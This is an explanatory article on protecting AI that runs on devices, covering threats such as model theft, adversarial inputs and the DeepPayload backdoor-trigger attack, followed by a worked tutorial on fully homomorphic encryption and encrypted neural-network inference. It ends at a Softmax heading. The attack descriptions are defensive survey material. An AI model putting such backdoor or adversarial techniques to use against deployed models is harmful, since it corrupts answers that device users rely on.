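# Security for devices that run AI: computing on encrypted data, hardware protection and verification of learned models

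## What an AI device has to protect, and from whom

Phones, cameras, cars, medical devices and televisions now run neural networks on their own chips. Inference, which means running a trained model on a new input, traditionally took place in data centres. *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020), a blog post from the chip designer Arm, gives four reasons for moving it onto devices: private data stays on the device, the network carries less traffic, answers come sooner, and the battery lasts longer because the radio stays off.

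The move also exposes the model to strangers. A company can control who enters and administers a data centre, but it sells devices to anyone who pays, and a buyer can open the device, reprogram it or leave it on a badly secured home network. Security for devices that run AI covers both this risk and the reverse one, in which a device sends private data to a server that the user cannot inspect.

### From a sound to an answer

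A smart speaker is a convenient example because it raises nearly every problem in the field. A small network on the device listens all day for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When it detects a match, it starts cloud services for the harder job of recognising the speech that follows (Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*). Jakuš and Džapo (2025, *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU*) built a system that detects the wake word "Marvin" on a microcontroller, a cheap computer on a single chip, and published enough detail to trace a sound through the whole system.

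The network processes one second of sound at a time. The microphone delivers that second as 16,000 numbers, which go into the chip's working memory. The processor cuts the second into 98 overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, measures the energy of each slice in 40 frequency bands spaced to roughly match human hearing, and condenses the result to 20 numbers per slice. This gives a grid of 98 by 20, or 1,960 numbers, which engineers call features.

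The features then go to the accelerator, a part of the chip that does a neural network's arithmetic quickly. The accelerator also uses the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. The chip keeps these in flash memory, where they survive a power cut. The accelerator outputs a score for "Marvin" between 0 and 1. In a commercial speaker, a high enough score starts the upload.

Jakuš and Džapo measured 228 milliseconds for one run of the network on the ordinary processor and 3.8 milliseconds on the accelerator. Any protection that keeps the network off the accelerator therefore makes each run take about 59 times as long, before adding any overhead of its own.

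### What the network computes

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple unit. The unit takes some numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the others alone:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without the non-linear step, each of the network's outputs would be just a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had.

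The first layer of the "Marvin" network slides 32 windows across the grid of features. Each window has nine weights and a constant, so the layer has 320 learned numbers. The second layer has 64 windows that each take all 32 outputs of the first as input, which adds 18,496 more. Two small layers at the end combine the results into the score. The network has 27,649 learned numbers in total, which is tiny by current standards, but one pass through it takes about 6.4 million multiplications because each window is applied at many positions.

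Those numbers start with 32 bits each. Quantisation stores them and does the arithmetic with fewer bits, usually 8. Each number r becomes a whole number q times a scale s that a group of numbers shares, so r ≈ s·q. If the weights of a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and q runs from −127 to 127, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1 becomes q = 25, which stands for 0.098. The chip multiplies and adds whole numbers, which is fast, and rescales at the end of each layer.

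Rounding to 8 bits cut Jakuš and Džapo's network from 108 to 28 kilobytes and its accuracy from 99.14% to 97.06%. Only 195 of the 11,005 test recordings contain the wake word "Marvin", so a network that never fired would score 98.2%. The error counts are more informative. False alarms rose from 64 to 309, while missed wake words fell from 31 to 15. Some of the shift may come from training and not from rounding, since the 8-bit version was trained with simulated 8-bit arithmetic. Either way, the network in the device makes different mistakes from the full-precision one, so a test or proof about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

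### Three things worth protecting

**The user's data** comes first for most people. In the speaker, this data is audio from the home. *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, by Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues, reports that an accidental activation can send up to a minute of recorded speech to the cloud. False alarms like the 309 in a test set can therefore expose private speech.

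**The owner's weights** are often a trade secret. Training can be very expensive, but the resulting weights may be a 30-kilobyte array in flash memory that can be copied in a moment. Vakulenko notes that a model can also reveal information about its training data. A thief may want the exact weights or just a model that behaves the same way. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* treats these as two kinds of theft, and the second is harder to prevent because an attacker can train an imitation on the original's outputs without access to the weights.

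The third thing to protect is **the correctness of the answer**. An attacker who can replace or edit the model controls what the device concludes from its sensors. A speaker could wake at the wrong word, or a car could misread a sign. Attackers do not need the training data for this. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes an attack called DeepPayload, which inserts a hidden trigger into a finished, compiled model and worked on 54 of 116 real Android apps.

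These assets have different owners, which complicates protecting them. The maker of a smart speaker wants to hide the model's weights from the user, and the user wants to hide their speech from the maker, so each treats the other as a possible attacker.

### Four attackers

A remote intruder gets in over the network through a software flaw. Televisions with microphones are similar to smart speakers, and Arntz (2026), in *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode*, reports that flaws in LG sets could let attackers record conversations.

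The device's own user is in a much stronger position, with full control of the software and unlimited time. For the model's owner, this is the attacker to plan for, but the evidence suggests that most owners have not. In one study covered by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, many directly from the app packages.

Another kind of attacker uses laboratory equipment to measure the chip's power use or radio emissions, or to disturb the chip until it makes a mistake. Arm's *Five Steps to Successful Threat Modelling* lists expensive methods such as ion beams and microscopy probes, but Vakulenko notes that automated tools have put some physical attacks within reach of casual hackers. If a million speakers hold the same decryption key, an attacker only has to open one to get it, and can do the rest of the attack in software.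 However, the Android study found that extraction through memory or side channels (physical traces such as timing) often worked in a testbed and then failed on real apps.

The last attacker is the operator of a server that helps the device. Operators don't need to break in, because users send them the data. The data can be event counts rather than recordings. Sharma's *No mic?* relays one researcher's claim that a 2025 Samsung television counts events such as barking dogs and crying babies and logs the counts on Samsung's servers. Samsung advertises the sound detection but not the reporting.

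### Why ordinary encryption runs out

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes three states of data: in transit across a network, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Most devices already encrypt much of their data, and standard encryption protects data well in the first two states.

The third is hard to protect because ordinary ciphers don't allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If the chip multiplied an encrypted number by a weight, the result would be meaningless. To compute the weighted sums, it has to decrypt the weights and put them in memory next to the features, which arrived from the microphone unencrypted. Anyone who can read that memory during the computation can read both. The cloud server must likewise decrypt the speech before it can transcribe it. The European Data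 Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Confidential computing* that unauthorised people may read or change data while a cloud service processes it unencrypted.

There is good evidence that the gap matters in practice. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the model inside an app and uses the app's own code to run it. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Encrypting the model file did little to stop this, because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. Audio can be exposed in a similar way. Amir (2026), in *Researchers can make headphones leak audio through a wall*, reports on an eavesdropping attack called InjectEave that encryption cannot stop because the audio leaks after the headphones have decoded it, though the attack has limits.

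Three kinds of methods can help protect an AI device. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, so it can run a neural network on data it never sees. Trusted execution environments are parts of a processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system, so the model and data can be decrypted there and stay encrypted everywhere else. Verification programs try to prove that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given set.

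### Adversarial inputs

The third family exists largely because secrecy alone does not protect a network against adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often by an amount too small for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Given a network f, an ordinary input x and a limit ε, the attacker looks for a change δ that alters no number in x by more than ε, such that f(x + δ) is wrong, or is a particular wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

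Small changes can do this because they add up. Suppose a unit takes in all 1,960 features, with weights that average 0.05 in size. Moving every feature by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the weighted sum by 1,960 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.98, which could easily push a score across a threshold. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

In a real network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows which way to nudge each input number to push the output the wrong way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes two methods that use it. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, while projected gradient descent takes many and pulls the input back within the limit on changes after each. Both need the network's weights, so they are called white-box attacks.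 A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, or can build a substitute network, attack that, and hope the same input also fools the original.

Keeping the weights secret also helps keep the answers correct. In one experiment from the Tsiatsikas review, researchers converted compiled phone models back into a form that let them compute gradients, and their attacks succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. Hiding the weights is not enough, though, because another black-box method in the same review fooled an Android malware detector 99% of the time, with 77 queries on average.

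Attacks are harder to carry out through sound than through images. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who could make a recording that sounds almost identical to the original but that a speech recogniser transcribes as any text they choose. That attack feeds a file directly to the recogniser. To attack a smart speaker in a kitchen, the attacker has to play the sound through the air, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) treats this as a separate case. Attacks that work through the air are typically audible to people, as *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) acknowledges before trying to make them less audible, but they can still go unnoticed if nobody is home. The attacker needs only a loudspeaker within earshot of the device, not a software flaw or a laboratory. Ahmed and colleagues confirmed that adversaries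 can systematically set off false activations, so an error by the wake-word network can directly cause a leak of speech.

### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that defenders have worked less on adversarial inputs than one would expect given all this. They searched Scopus for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for on-device inference. They report reviewing 71 papers, but their selection tally comes to 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. The other ten are probably the earlier surveys they also discuss.

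Four of the 17 attack papers are about model theft. According to the abstract, half of the defence papers are about it too, but the detailed count is higher, at 27 of 44. Six attack papers are about adversarial inputs, but no defence papers are.

The imbalance is probably real, but zero overstates it. With 17 attack papers, reclassifying one moves a share by six percentage points, and the reviewers filed the gradient-recovery experiment above under theft because extraction was its main contribution. The search terms also matter, because the defence query included terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "model protection" but not "robust" or "adversarial". At least one paper that fits the subject exactly is missing. *SpotOn* (Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen, 2024) presents a wake-word pipeline that detects adversarial sounds and recovers from them on small devices. *Quantitative Analysis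 of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) is also absent.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences against adversarial inputs that seemed effective against weak attacks but then failed against stronger ones. They consider three approaches the most promising: training on adversarial examples, averaging a network's answers under random noise, and formal verification. The first two reduce accuracy, and the third requires a great deal of computation.

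## How computing on encrypted data works

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) protects the user's data from the operator of a server that helps the device. The device sends its input as a ciphertext (encrypted data) and gets back an encrypted answer that only the device can decrypt.

Some older ciphers allow limited computation on encrypted data. RSA encrypts a message m by raising it to a fixed power e and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Multiplying two ciphertexts therefore gives the encryption of the product of their messages, because m₁ᵉ × m₂ᵉ = (m₁m₂)ᵉ. RSA has no similar way to add encrypted messages. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) calls such schemes partially homomorphic, and uses "somewhat homomorphic" for schemes that can both add and multiply but allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions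 of Encrypted Data* traces the idea of a scheme without limits to Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos in 1978. Gentry found the first secure one in 2009.

Addition and multiplication are enough because any program can be written as a circuit of logic gates, and each gate can be computed with arithmetic on zeros and ones. x AND y is xy, and NOT x is 1 − x. Without a further condition, the server could return the original ciphertexts with the program and leave the device to decrypt them and run the program itself. Gentry therefore requires the returned ciphertext to be no larger than a newly encrypted one and no harder to decrypt, however long the computation was.

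The circuit also has to be the same for every input. An ordinary binary search checks only a few items in a sorted list, but an encrypted search has to process them all, since skipping some would reveal that they didn't matter. This requirement adds little work for neural networks like the wake-word detector, because they do the same multiplications whatever the input.

### A toy cipher

A cipher with very small numbers shows most of the mechanism. All its arithmetic is modulo 1,000, which keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000, so 1,064 becomes 64 and −797 becomes 203. The device's secret key is 7. Messages are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the device multiplies each by 100 before encrypting it.

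To encrypt a message m, the device picks a random number a, called the mask, and a small random number e, called the noise. It then computes

b = 7a + 100m + e (mod 1,000)

and sends the pair (a, b). For the message 2, with mask 123 and noise 3, the sum is 861 + 200 + 3 = 1,064, so the ciphertext is (123, 64). For the message 3, with mask 456 and noise −2, it is 3,192 + 300 − 2 = 3,490, which gives (456, 490).

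To decrypt, the device subtracts 7a from b. The ciphertext (123, 64) gives 64 − 861 = −797, which is 203 modulo 1000. The nearest hundred is 200, so the message is 2. Another encryption of 2, with mask 800 and noise −1, is (800, 799). The server can't tell that the two ciphertexts contain the same message.

The server can still compute with the ciphertexts. Adding the ciphertexts of 2 and 3 part by part gives (579, 554). The device decrypts this to 554 − 4,053 = −3,499, which wraps around to 501 and rounds to 500, the encoding of 5. The masks and messages were added together, and so was the noise, which is now 3 − 2 = 1.

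Multiplying by a weight works the same way, as long as the server knows the weight. Four times (123, 64) is (492, 256), which decrypts to 812, so the answer is 8. The noise has grown from 3 to 12. A unit in a neural network needs only addition and multiplication by known weights to compute its weighted sum. A unit with weights 2 and 1 would compute 2 × (123, 64) + (456, 490) = (702, 618), which decrypts to 704, so the answer is 7, or 2 × 2 + 1 × 3.

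Rounding fails once the noise reaches 50. A weight of 17 would raise the noise in (123, 64) to 51, so the device would read the wrong digit. Messages are also limited to 9, because larger values wrap round, starting again from 0.

### Learning with errors

The toy example is not secure, because there are only 1,000 possible secrets. An attacker who knows that the two ciphertexts contain 2 and 3 and that the noise is never larger than 5 can try every secret on (123, 64), which leaves 11 candidates. Testing those on (456, 490) leaves only the correct secret, 7.

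Real schemes replace the 7 with a long list of secret numbers s₁ … sₙ, often hundreds or thousands of them, and use an equally long list of random masks:

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + scaled message + e (mod q)

Recovering the secret list from many such equations is called the learning-with-errors problem, or LWE. Boddeti's *Encrypted Machine Learning* explains why it is hard by starting with easier versions. Without the noise, it is a system of linear equations, which school algebra solves. With noise but no modulus, least squares gives a good estimate, as it does when a scientist fits a line through imperfect measurements. With both, algebra fails because eliminating unknowns multiplies the noise until it covers the whole range from 0 to q, and least squares fails because the wrap-around means that a small error can no longer be recognised as small.

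Most of the evidence that LWE is hard comes from *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the current version of the 2005 paper that introduced the problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some questions about lattices, such as the shortest distance between two points, seem very hard to answer even approximately. Regev proved that an efficient method for solving LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst cases of these lattice problems. This doesn't prove that LWE is hard, because nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard. Boddeti's slides label LWE "NP-hard", a stronger claim than Regev proved.

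Plain LWE is wasteful. With a secret of 1,024 numbers, each encrypted number needs 1,024 masks and a b. Encrypting 1,024 numbers therefore takes 1,049,600. Ring-LWE cuts this to 2,048 by treating the numbers as the coefficients of one polynomial, m₀ + m₁X + m₂X² and so on. The secret, mask and noise become polynomials too, and the ciphertext is a pair:

b(X) = a(X)s(X) + scaled m(X) + e(X)

Multiplying polynomials makes them longer, so the scheme keeps them to N coefficients by replacing Xᴺ with −1. This added structure makes the scheme efficient, but attackers can also try to exploit it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, a new quantum algorithm solves some versions of ring-LWE far faster than expected as N grows, but it needs far too much computation to be practical at the sizes in current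 encryption standards and doesn't improve attacks on plain LWE.

### Multiplying two ciphertexts

A server that multiplies two encrypted numbers has a harder job than one that multiplies an encrypted number by a known weight. In the toy, decryption computes b − as, where s is the secret. Multiplying the decryption formulas of two ciphertexts gives

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

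The server doesn't know s, but it can compute the three coefficients. For (123, 64) and (456, 490), they are 31,360, 89,454 and 56,088. Each message was scaled by 100, so the product is scaled by 10,000. To return the scale to 100, the server divides each coefficient by 100 and rounds. The result is a ciphertext with three parts: 314, 895 and 561.

The device decrypts the product as 314 − 895 × 7 + 561 × 49 = 21,538, which is 538 modulo 1,000. This rounds to 5 instead of the correct answer, 6, because the noise has grown to −62, past the limit of 50. Most of that noise comes from the wrap-around. Decrypting (456, 490) gives 298 − 3,000 before the device takes the remainder, and in the product the −3,000 multiplies the other ciphertext's noise of 3. After division by 100, this term contributes −90.

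A larger modulus fixes this. With a modulus of 1,000,000 and a scale of 100,000, the same messages and noises would give a product with noise below 400, and rounding would fail only if the noise reached 50,000. Moduli used in practice are often hundreds of bits long.

The ciphertext's third part is also a problem, because further multiplications would add more parts. To let the server remove it, the device provides an encryption of s², here 49, under the secret s. The server multiplies that encryption by the third part, 561, to get an ordinary two-part ciphertext of 561 × 49, which it adds to the other two parts. This step is called relinearisation because it turns a formula containing s² back into one that is linear in s.

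Relinearising this way would also multiply the noise in the encrypted 49 by 561. To reduce this noise, the device commonly provides encryptions of 49, 490 and 4,900. The server splits 561 into its digits and computes 5 × 4,900 + 6 × 490 + 1 × 49. If each encryption has noise of 1, the total noise is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12.

### Levels

Noise grows especially fast when each multiplication uses the result of the previous one. Suppose a fresh ciphertext has noise of 1,000, the modulus is 10³⁰, and each multiplication squares the noise. Three multiplications in a row raise the noise to 10⁶, 10¹² and 10²⁴, and a fourth would make it exceed the modulus.

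The server can do much better by dividing the ciphertext by 1,000 after every multiplication. The noise then drops back to about 1,000, while the modulus shrinks from 10³⁰ to 10²⁷, then 10²⁴, and so on. This allows eight multiplications in a row instead of three. Cryptographers call each reduction in the modulus a level. A ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each successive multiplication uses one up.

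A bigger modulus provides more levels, but it also makes the LWE problem easier unless the secret gets longer, and a longer secret slows every operation. Designers therefore try to give a program only the levels it needs. Kun (2026), a developer of Google's homomorphic encryption compiler HEIR, published the settings for a small network that detects credit card fraud. The settings provide 15 levels of 24 bits each on top of a 30-bit base, which suggests a modulus of about 390 bits. The network can finish before these levels run out.

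### Bootstrapping

Larger networks exhaust the noise budget. Decryption would remove the noise, but the server can't decrypt, and sending the ciphertext back to the device for a refresh would defeat much of the purpose of offloading the computation. Gentry solved this by having the server run the decryption procedure itself, under encryption.

The device gives the server an encrypted copy of the device's secret key in advance. When the noise in a ciphertext has grown almost large enough to make decryption fail, the server computes the decryption formula on that ciphertext, treating its parts as ordinary known numbers and using the encrypted key wherever the formula calls for the key. Decryption outputs the message, so running it with the encrypted key outputs a new encryption of the message. The rounding step in decryption removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext has only the noise from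 the computation that produced it.

Gentry compares bootstrapping to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there and continues assembling the ring. This works only if unlocking takes less than a minute. Similarly, a scheme can bootstrap only if it can evaluate its own decryption procedure plus at least one more operation.

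In the toy example, the device decrypts (579, 554) by computing 554 − 579 × 7 = −3,499, adding 4,000 to get 501, and rounding. A server that has only an encrypted 7 can easily multiply it by the known 579. Adding the right multiple of 1,000 and rounding are hard, because the server can't tell from the ciphertext which additions or multiplications would do either step.

The scheme in Gentry's paper, which hides bits in numbers close to multiples of a secret odd number p, can't run its own decryption on encrypted data. Decryption divides by p, which takes more multiplications in a row than the noise allows. Gentry solved this by publishing a long list of numbers in which a small hidden subset adds up to almost exactly 1/p. Whoever encrypts or computes can then do most of the division publicly in advance, so decryption only has to add a few numbers. This step, called squashing, requires the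 extra assumption that finding the hidden subset is hard. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) explains that the later schemes built on LWE and ring-LWE don't need squashing.

### Four schemes in use

Most current work uses four schemes. Three are named after their inventors' initials, and the fourth, TFHE, is named after the mathematical object it works on. *PixCrypt* (2026) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sort the schemes by the data they handle, roughly as follows.

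| Scheme | What one ciphertext holds | Results | Non-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV and BGV | Thousands of integers | Exact | Built from additions and multiplications |
| TFHE | One bit or small integer | Exact | Look-up table |
| CKKS | Thousands of real numbers | Approximate | Approximated by additions and multiplications |

Like the toy example, BFV keeps the message in the large digits and the noise in the small ones, while BGV does the reverse. With messages from 0 to 9, a BGV-style cipher would add noise in multiples of 10, so the message 2 with noise 3 becomes 32, and the device reads the message from the last digit.

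TFHE implements look-up tables through bootstrapping. This works like a wheel with 1,000 positions on which the server has written the answers to some function f, with f(5) at positions 450 to 549, f(6) at 550 to 649, and so on. The server turns the wheel by b − 7a positions and reads the entry at the top. For the ciphertext (579, 554), the wheel turns 501 places, which brings f(5) to the top. Full turns leave the wheel where it started, which removes the multiples of 1,000, and any noise below 50 still gives the same answer, so the wheel does both hard parts of decryption.

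The server must not learn how far the wheel has turned. It works through the secret key one encrypted bit at a time, and for each bit it computes an encrypted choice between leaving the wheel where it is and turning it a little further. Ko (2025) calls this blind rotation in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. In the real scheme, the wheel is a ring-LWE polynomial, and multiplying it by X moves every coefficient one place.

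The function can be anything that fits in the table, including ReLU, and applying it adds no computation to the refresh, according to *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor* (2025). However, TFHE has to refresh each small number separately.

CKKS suits neural networks because it works on real numbers and tolerates small errors. To encrypt 3.14 with a scale of 1,000, the device encrypts 3,140. If the noise is 2, the device later decrypts 3,142 and divides by 1,000 to get 3.142. The error stays in the answer because no rounding step removes it. Multiplying encryptions of 3.14 and 2.5 gives an encryption of 3,140 × 2,500 = 7,850,000, with a scale of a million. The server divides by 1,000 to get 7,850, which represents 7.85 at the original scale. This step, called rescaling, uses up one level. Quantised networks do something similar at the end of each layer. By the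 end of Kun's fraud-detection network, the encrypted computation had lost about two bits of precision compared with the unencrypted one.

When a CKKS ciphertext runs out of levels, the server starts treating its modulus as larger. Doing this to the toy ciphertext (579, 554) would make it decrypt to −3,499, which is 501 − 4 × 1,000. The server then has to remove an unknown multiple of 1,000 from an encrypted number. It uses a sine wave with a period of 1,000, whose value doesn't change when a multiple of 1,000 is added. The sine is almost a straight line near zero, so its value is nearly proportional to the message if the message is small compared with the modulus, which CKKS arranges. The server approximates the sine with additions and multiplications, which use up many of the levels it has just gained. Bootstrapping has long been the slowest part of FHE, though *TUTTI* (2026) brings the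 CKKS version below 3 milliseconds on a CPU.

### Packing thousands of values into one ciphertext

CKKS, BFV and BGV offset much of their computational overhead by computing on many numbers at once. This works because a polynomial can represent the list of values it takes at chosen points.

A small example uses polynomials with two coefficients, arithmetic modulo 5, and the rule X² = −1. The two points are X = 2 and X = 3, which satisfy the rule because 4 and 9 both equal −1 modulo 5. At these points, the polynomial 3X takes the values 6 and 9, which are 1 and 4 modulo 5, so it stands for the list (1, 4). The polynomial 4 + 4X takes the values 12 and 16, so it stands for (2, 1). The product of the two polynomials is 12X + 12X², which simplifies to 3 + 2X and stands for (2, 4). Multiplying the polynomials once has therefore multiplied the lists entry by entry, since 1 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4.

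Cryptographers call each place in the list a slot. CKKS uses complex numbers as its points and fits N/2 slots into a polynomial with N coefficients. With N = 65,536, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers. The wake-word detector's 1,960 features would fit in one ciphertext, and the server could multiply all of them by their weights in a single operation.

A unit in a neural network also has to add those products together, and adding or multiplying ciphertexts never mixes different slots. The server therefore needs a third operation, rotation, which shifts every value along by a chosen number of slots. Suppose the features are (1, 2, 3, 4) and the weights (2, 0, 1, 3):

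1. Multiplying slot by slot gives (2, 0, 3, 12).
2. Rotating that by two slots gives (3, 12, 2, 0), and adding the two lists gives (5, 12, 5, 12).
3. Rotating the new list by one slot gives (12, 5, 12, 5), and adding again gives (17, 17, 17, 17).

Every slot now holds the weighted sum, 17. Each rotation doubles the number of products summed in each slot, so 1,960 features, padded with zeros to 2,048, need 11 rotations.

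In the small polynomial example, the server rotates by replacing X with X³. Since 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, which are 3 and 2 modulo 5, this swaps the two points. The polynomial 3X becomes 3X³, or 2X, and takes the values 4 and 1, which is the original list in reverse order. Making the same substitution in a ciphertext gives a valid encryption under s(X³). The device's ordinary key s(X) can't decrypt it, so the server has to convert it back to an encryption under s(X). That conversion makes rotations require a lot of computation, and *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) describes it as overhead that packed schemes incur whenever values in different slots have to interact.

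### Evaluation keys

The server converts a rotated ciphertext back to the key s(X) using an encryption of s(X³) under s(X), which the device made in advance, just as it uses an encryption of s² to relinearise. Bootstrapping needs an encryption of the secret key itself. Together, these encryptions are the evaluation keys, which a server needs to compute on one user's ciphertexts but cannot use to decrypt them.

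Each rotation distance normally has its own key. Summing 2,048 slots in 11 rotations takes keys for distances 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 1. With only the key for distance 1, the server would need 2,047 rotations. Storing more keys therefore reduces computing, but the keys can take up a lot of space. Kun reports that the largest of the HEIR examples needs about 40 gigabytes of keys per user, mostly for bootstrapping. Users can't share keys, because each set encrypts one user's secret.

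Giving the server the secret key encrypted under itself requires a further assumption, called circular security, because ordinary security proofs only cover messages that don't depend on the key. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits this in the scheme described above, but noted that it is usually difficult to prove that none exists. The device can avoid the assumption by making a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, so that the server moves one step along the chain at every refresh. The device then has to decide in advance how long the longest computation will be.

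## Running a neural network on encrypted data

Before a server can run a neural network on ciphertexts, a developer must rewrite the network as additions, multiplications and rotations. Matrix products convert almost exactly, but activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, convert only approximately. The developer also has to fit the computation into a limited number of levels and add bootstraps where the levels would run out. Most systems use CKKS, the scheme for approximate real numbers. In most, the server holds the weights unencrypted, while the input and everything computed from it stay encrypted.

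### Matrix products

The rotate-and-add method computes one unit's weighted sum at a time. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units would need 12 rotations per unit, about 49,000 in total, and its results would end up in 4,096 separate ciphertexts. Reading the weights along diagonals avoids both problems.

Suppose a layer has the inputs (1, 2, 3) and three units with weights (1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 1). The correct outputs are 5, 12 and 5. The diagonals of this grid of weights, wrapping round at the edge, are (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (0, 1, 0). The server then works as follows:

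1. It multiplies the inputs by the first diagonal, slot by slot, which gives (1, 2, 3).
2. It rotates the inputs by one slot to (2, 3, 1) and multiplies by the second diagonal, which gives (4, 9, 2).
3. It rotates the inputs by two slots to (3, 1, 2) and multiplies by the third diagonal, which gives (0, 1, 0).
4. It adds the three results and gets (5, 12, 5).

All the outputs are now in one ciphertext, and the server needed only one rotation per diagonal. A standard shortcut reduces the number of rotations further. For 4,096 diagonals, the server makes 64 copies of the inputs, rotated by 0 to 63 slots, and reuses them for every group of 64 diagonals. It adds up the products in each group and rotates each sum once, by a multiple of 64. This takes about 126 rotations instead of 4,096. The server has to shift the weights in advance to compensate, which is easy because they aren't encrypted.

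These products lose almost no accuracy, but preparing the weights can take longer than multiplying by them, because the server has to encode each diagonal as a polynomial. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, adapted an earlier packing method to Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. With that method, one of the model's 32 layers needed 425,984 encoded pieces of weights, and preparing them took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds that the layer's matrix products took. Their own packing method, which reuses each encoded piece for several ciphertexts, cut the time for products with known weights from 41.4 to 5.3 seconds per layer.

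Llama is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and their attention step compares each token with the others. Both sides of that comparison come from the user's text, so the server has to multiply two encrypted matrices, which requires relinearisation as well as rotations.

### Activation functions

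CKKS can't test whether a number is negative, so it can't compute ReLU directly. The developer replaces ReLU with a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen range. Between −1 and 1, the best polynomial of degree 2 is

p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16

which is never off by more than 1/16. Outside that range, it fails quickly. At x = −4, ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives about 6. Stretching the polynomial to cover −8 to 8 fixes this, but the largest error rises from 1/16 to 1/2.

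A higher degree reduces the error. Fan and colleagues choose a range and a tolerance, then search for the lowest degree that keeps the error within the tolerance across the range. They cite a general bound under which the required degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. Because ReLU has a corner at zero, halving the error there takes roughly twice the degree. Smooth functions, such as the sigmoid or the GELU and SiLU used in transformers, need lower degrees.

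Higher-degree polynomials use up more levels, since computing x⁸ takes three multiplications in a row (x², x⁴, x⁸) and x⁶⁴ takes six. Fan and colleagues therefore tested how much error Llama could tolerate by adding random errors to the activation outputs of the unencrypted model and measuring the effect on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. They then allowed the polynomial for SiLU an error of up to 0.02 instead of the usual 0.00024, which reduced its average degree from 64 to 23 and its depth from about 6.2 levels per layer to 4.8.

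Perplexity was 12.67 with the exact functions and 12.79 with either set of polynomials. The increase is small and the looser tolerance didn't add to it, but the test used only 1,016 tokens and ran without encryption, so it doesn't include the noise from CKKS. In a separate encrypted test of a single prompt, all three runs produced the expected next token.

### Keeping values inside the range

The range is harder to choose for language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that these outliers require a wide range, so every slot needs a high-degree polynomial even though almost none hold a large value. Bootstrapping also takes more computation because it needs more precision.

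They reduce the outliers in two ways without retraining the model. They put a few fixed tokens before the user's text, which keeps the extreme values that tend to appear at the start of a text away from the encrypted tokens. They also rotate the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value in one coordinate across many. Fan and colleagues use the same kind of rotation and build it into the weights beforehand, so it adds no work during inference.

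Even then, the developer only knows the ranges from examples. Fan and colleagues recorded the extremes on sample text and widened them by a factor of 1.2. An unusual input could still fall outside the widened range, and the server couldn't detect this because it can't read the values. The user would decrypt a wrong answer with no warning. *FastFFN*, a poster by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, shows that the GELU polynomial in an earlier system, NEXUS, has a huge error for inputs outside −8 to 8.

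Lookup tables avoid polynomials but are slow. In the same poster's comparison, PEGASUS, a table-based method, took 749 milliseconds per GELU value, while the usual polynomial approach took 7 to 8.5 milliseconds.

### Softmax

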